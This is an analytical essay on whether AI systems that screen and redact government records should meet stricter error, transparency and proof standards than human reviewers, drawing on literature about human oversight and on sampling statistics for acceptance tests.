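Victims usually seek a remedy from the organisation. Epstein's victims sued the US government, and Britain's data-protection regulator fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland for its leaked spreadsheet. Neither kind of action depends on whether a person or a machine did the screening. Using a model could still make it harder to win damages under the US Privacy Act, because officials could say they didn't know the model would miss a name and so deny that the leak was intentional or wilful.

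That excuse would be weaker if the agency had to keep its test results and name an official who approved the system. Requiring the machine to make fewer errors would reduce the number of victims, but wouldn't make it easier for the remaining victims to hold anyone responsible.

### The case for an equal standard

A witness whose address leaks is in the same danger whether a clerk or a model missed it. Someone who asked for a harmless record loses just as much whichever of them withholds it. On this view, the agency should choose the arrangement that does the least total harm through leaks and needless secrecy.

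A stricter limit for machines can increase the number of sensitive documents leaked. Suppose human reviewers would leak 2,000 documents and a machine would leak 1,000, and both would wrongly withhold the same number. If the rules allow people to leak 2,000 but machines only 500, the agency must keep using people, and the stricter limit causes 1,000 extra leaks.

Delay harms people too. If people need three years to read every page and a machine-assisted review takes three months, a family asking how a relative died in custody waits 33 months longer for an answer when people read everything. Protecting a witness may justify that delay, but catching a few old phone numbers probably doesn't.

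Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that a less accurate machine is sometimes the better choice. A system that diagnoses deadly diseases without a doctor, for example, may find a disease early enough to treat it or save money that can help other patients. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* similarly notes that even a modestly accurate system can ease workloads and widen access to care.

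Mainz and colleagues accept two limits on this argument. The savings must produce a larger benefit elsewhere, and on many moral views, small benefits to many people cannot justify grave harm to a few. An agency could therefore accept a few more leaked phone numbers if its reviewers spent the time saved on files about informants. It would be much harder to justify exposing one more informant so that thousands of people could read trade statistics sooner.

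Accuracy, measured as the share of correct decisions, does not suit screening, because a machine can score well by clearing everything when little of the material is sensitive. An agency would need to compare machines with people separately on leaks and on over-withholding.

The agency also has to decide which people to compare the machine with. Mainz and colleagues use the best human reasonably available to make the decision as the comparison. An agency with three experts and a million documents can't expect them to read everything, so it should compare the machine with the temporary staff it would otherwise hire. If nobody would read the files, the alternatives to using the machine are to keep them closed or release them unread.

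Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate an AI that made errors as often as humans but made different ones. Suppose that a model and a human team each leak 1,000 names, but most of the model's leaks are foreign surnames that it did not recognise as names. Immigrants would bear much more of the harm from the model's errors than from the team's. An equal standard should therefore cover the error rate for each group of people as well as the overall rate.

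### Whether machines must explain more

Philosophers have argued mainly about transparency, meaning how well a person or machine can explain a decision. Zerilli and colleagues think many proposals hold machines to an unrealistic standard. People often construct reasons for their decisions afterwards and don't know what really influenced them. If such reasons are good enough from people, machines should only have to provide similar ones, such as which facts counted most or what would have changed the result. For example, a screening model could flag a nickname in the second line as its reason for withholding a paragraph.

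There is some evidence of a double standard. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to unexplained decisions by algorithms than by humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, under which we should by default require machines to be more transparent than people when the burden is reasonable. They discuss the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In everyday terms, the aircraft's software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation leaves out the design fault. The software relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. Engineers can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can with a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what machines do. They add that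 some networks combine their inputs in ways that match no human concept, so no one can explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and reasons.

In the *Datel* lawsuit, a software fault hid part of some emails from Microsoft's reviewers, who thought the emails were not privileged. To fix the fault and prevent another leak, someone has to know what text reached the reviewers, and knowing what they thought of the emails does not help with that.

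An agency can cheaply record which version of a model screened a document, what text the model received and what score it gave. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument is a good reason to require these records. Recording a human reviewer's work in the same detail would cost far more and intrude on the reviewer's privacy.

Rejecting a model just because nobody can explain every step behind its scores would be a mistake. If a simpler system can be fully explained but leaks 2,000 documents, and an opaque one leaks 1,000, insisting on full explanations means 1,000 more leaked documents. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that other considerations can override their default, so they could agree with Zerilli and colleagues about this case.

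### Human oversight as false comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 40 such policies and rejects the idea that a machine need only meet an ordinary standard if a person watches over it. He argues that people cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies let agencies and vendors "shirk accountability" for the harm their algorithms cause. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out the irony that governments adopt algorithms to make up for people's failings and then ask people to oversee the algorithms. Green also notes that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

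His argument applies well to redaction. A specialist who approves AI-proposed redactions may read about a thousand correct pages before reaching one with an exposed name. If she misses it, the agency can say that a trained employee approved the page, and she takes the blame for a leak that her managers made likely when they set her pace and chose the software.

But human checks sometimes work, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed. Green's evidence is a better reason to question whether a check works than to go without one.

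His own proposal would therefore require an agency to justify an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before using the algorithm. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. A redaction office could produce the evidence by planting known errors among the pages its staff check at their normal pace.

The public review might be less useful. The medical surveys suggest that people find a human checker reassuring, so they might approve a check that reassures them without preventing many leaks. The agency also could not show the public the classified passages its reviewers had missed, but it could publish the catch rate and let cleared outside experts verify it.

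Blame would be fairer if the agency also had to publish how much time it allowed per page. A specialist who catches 80% of missing redactions at two minutes a page but 40% at one minute should not be blamed for the extra misses when a manager halves the time.

### More proof or fewer errors

A stricter standard for machines can be one of performance, which allows them fewer errors than people, or one of proof, which allows them the same number of errors but requires more evidence that they stay within that limit.

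Most of the arguments for treating machines differently support more proof:

| Reason for a stricter standard | Extra proof it supports | Does it support a lower error limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its mistakes | Samples before each release, including separate samples of unusual document types | Only if leaks do more harm together than apart |
| The model may fail on new material | A new test for each new topic and model version | No |
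| Text can mislead the model | Deliberate attempts to fool it | No, because an attacker can choose what leaks |
| Nobody can punish the model | Test records and a named official | No |
| People can inspect and change the model | Records of its version, input and scores | Only if fewer errors are cheap to achieve |
| The public wants fewer errors from machines | Published results | Weakly, since a lower limit may lead to more leaks by people |

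The best reason to demand fewer errors from a machine is that preventing them sometimes takes little extra work. If an agency can prevent 500 leaks by changing a threshold and reading a few thousand more documents, it should do so even if the machine already does better than people. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard would probably be right if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than humans. But the agency should also make easy improvements to its human reviewers' work, so this is an argument for reducing harm wherever that takes little extra work, whether a person or a machine does the screening.

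Proving that a machine works is expensive, which was Judge Peck's worry in *Rio Tinto*. If only machines have to pass a test, an agency may avoid the expense by choosing human reviewers whose errors nobody has measured. Its experience with those reviewers justifies testing them less only if it has found out what they missed. An agency that has never reread the documents its reviewers cleared doesn't know their error rate, however long they have worked there. It could have an expert reread a random sample of those documents, and then hold the machine and the people to the same error limit.

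A demanding test can also unintentionally impose a much lower error limit. Suppose that machines and people are each allowed to leak up to 1,000 of the 952,500 cleared documents, but the machine must also pass a test in which a random sample of 3,000 contains no leaks. A machine that leaks 100 documents, a tenth of the limit, would fail that test about 27% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it could leak no more than about 16 documents in the whole collection.

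With a larger sample, the agency is less likely to reject a machine that is well within the limit. If it reads 30,000 documents and accepts up to 22 leaks among them, a machine that leaks 1,000, the limit, still has only about a 5% chance of passing, but a machine that leaks 500 now passes about 95% of the time. Reading the larger sample takes 500 hours instead of 50.
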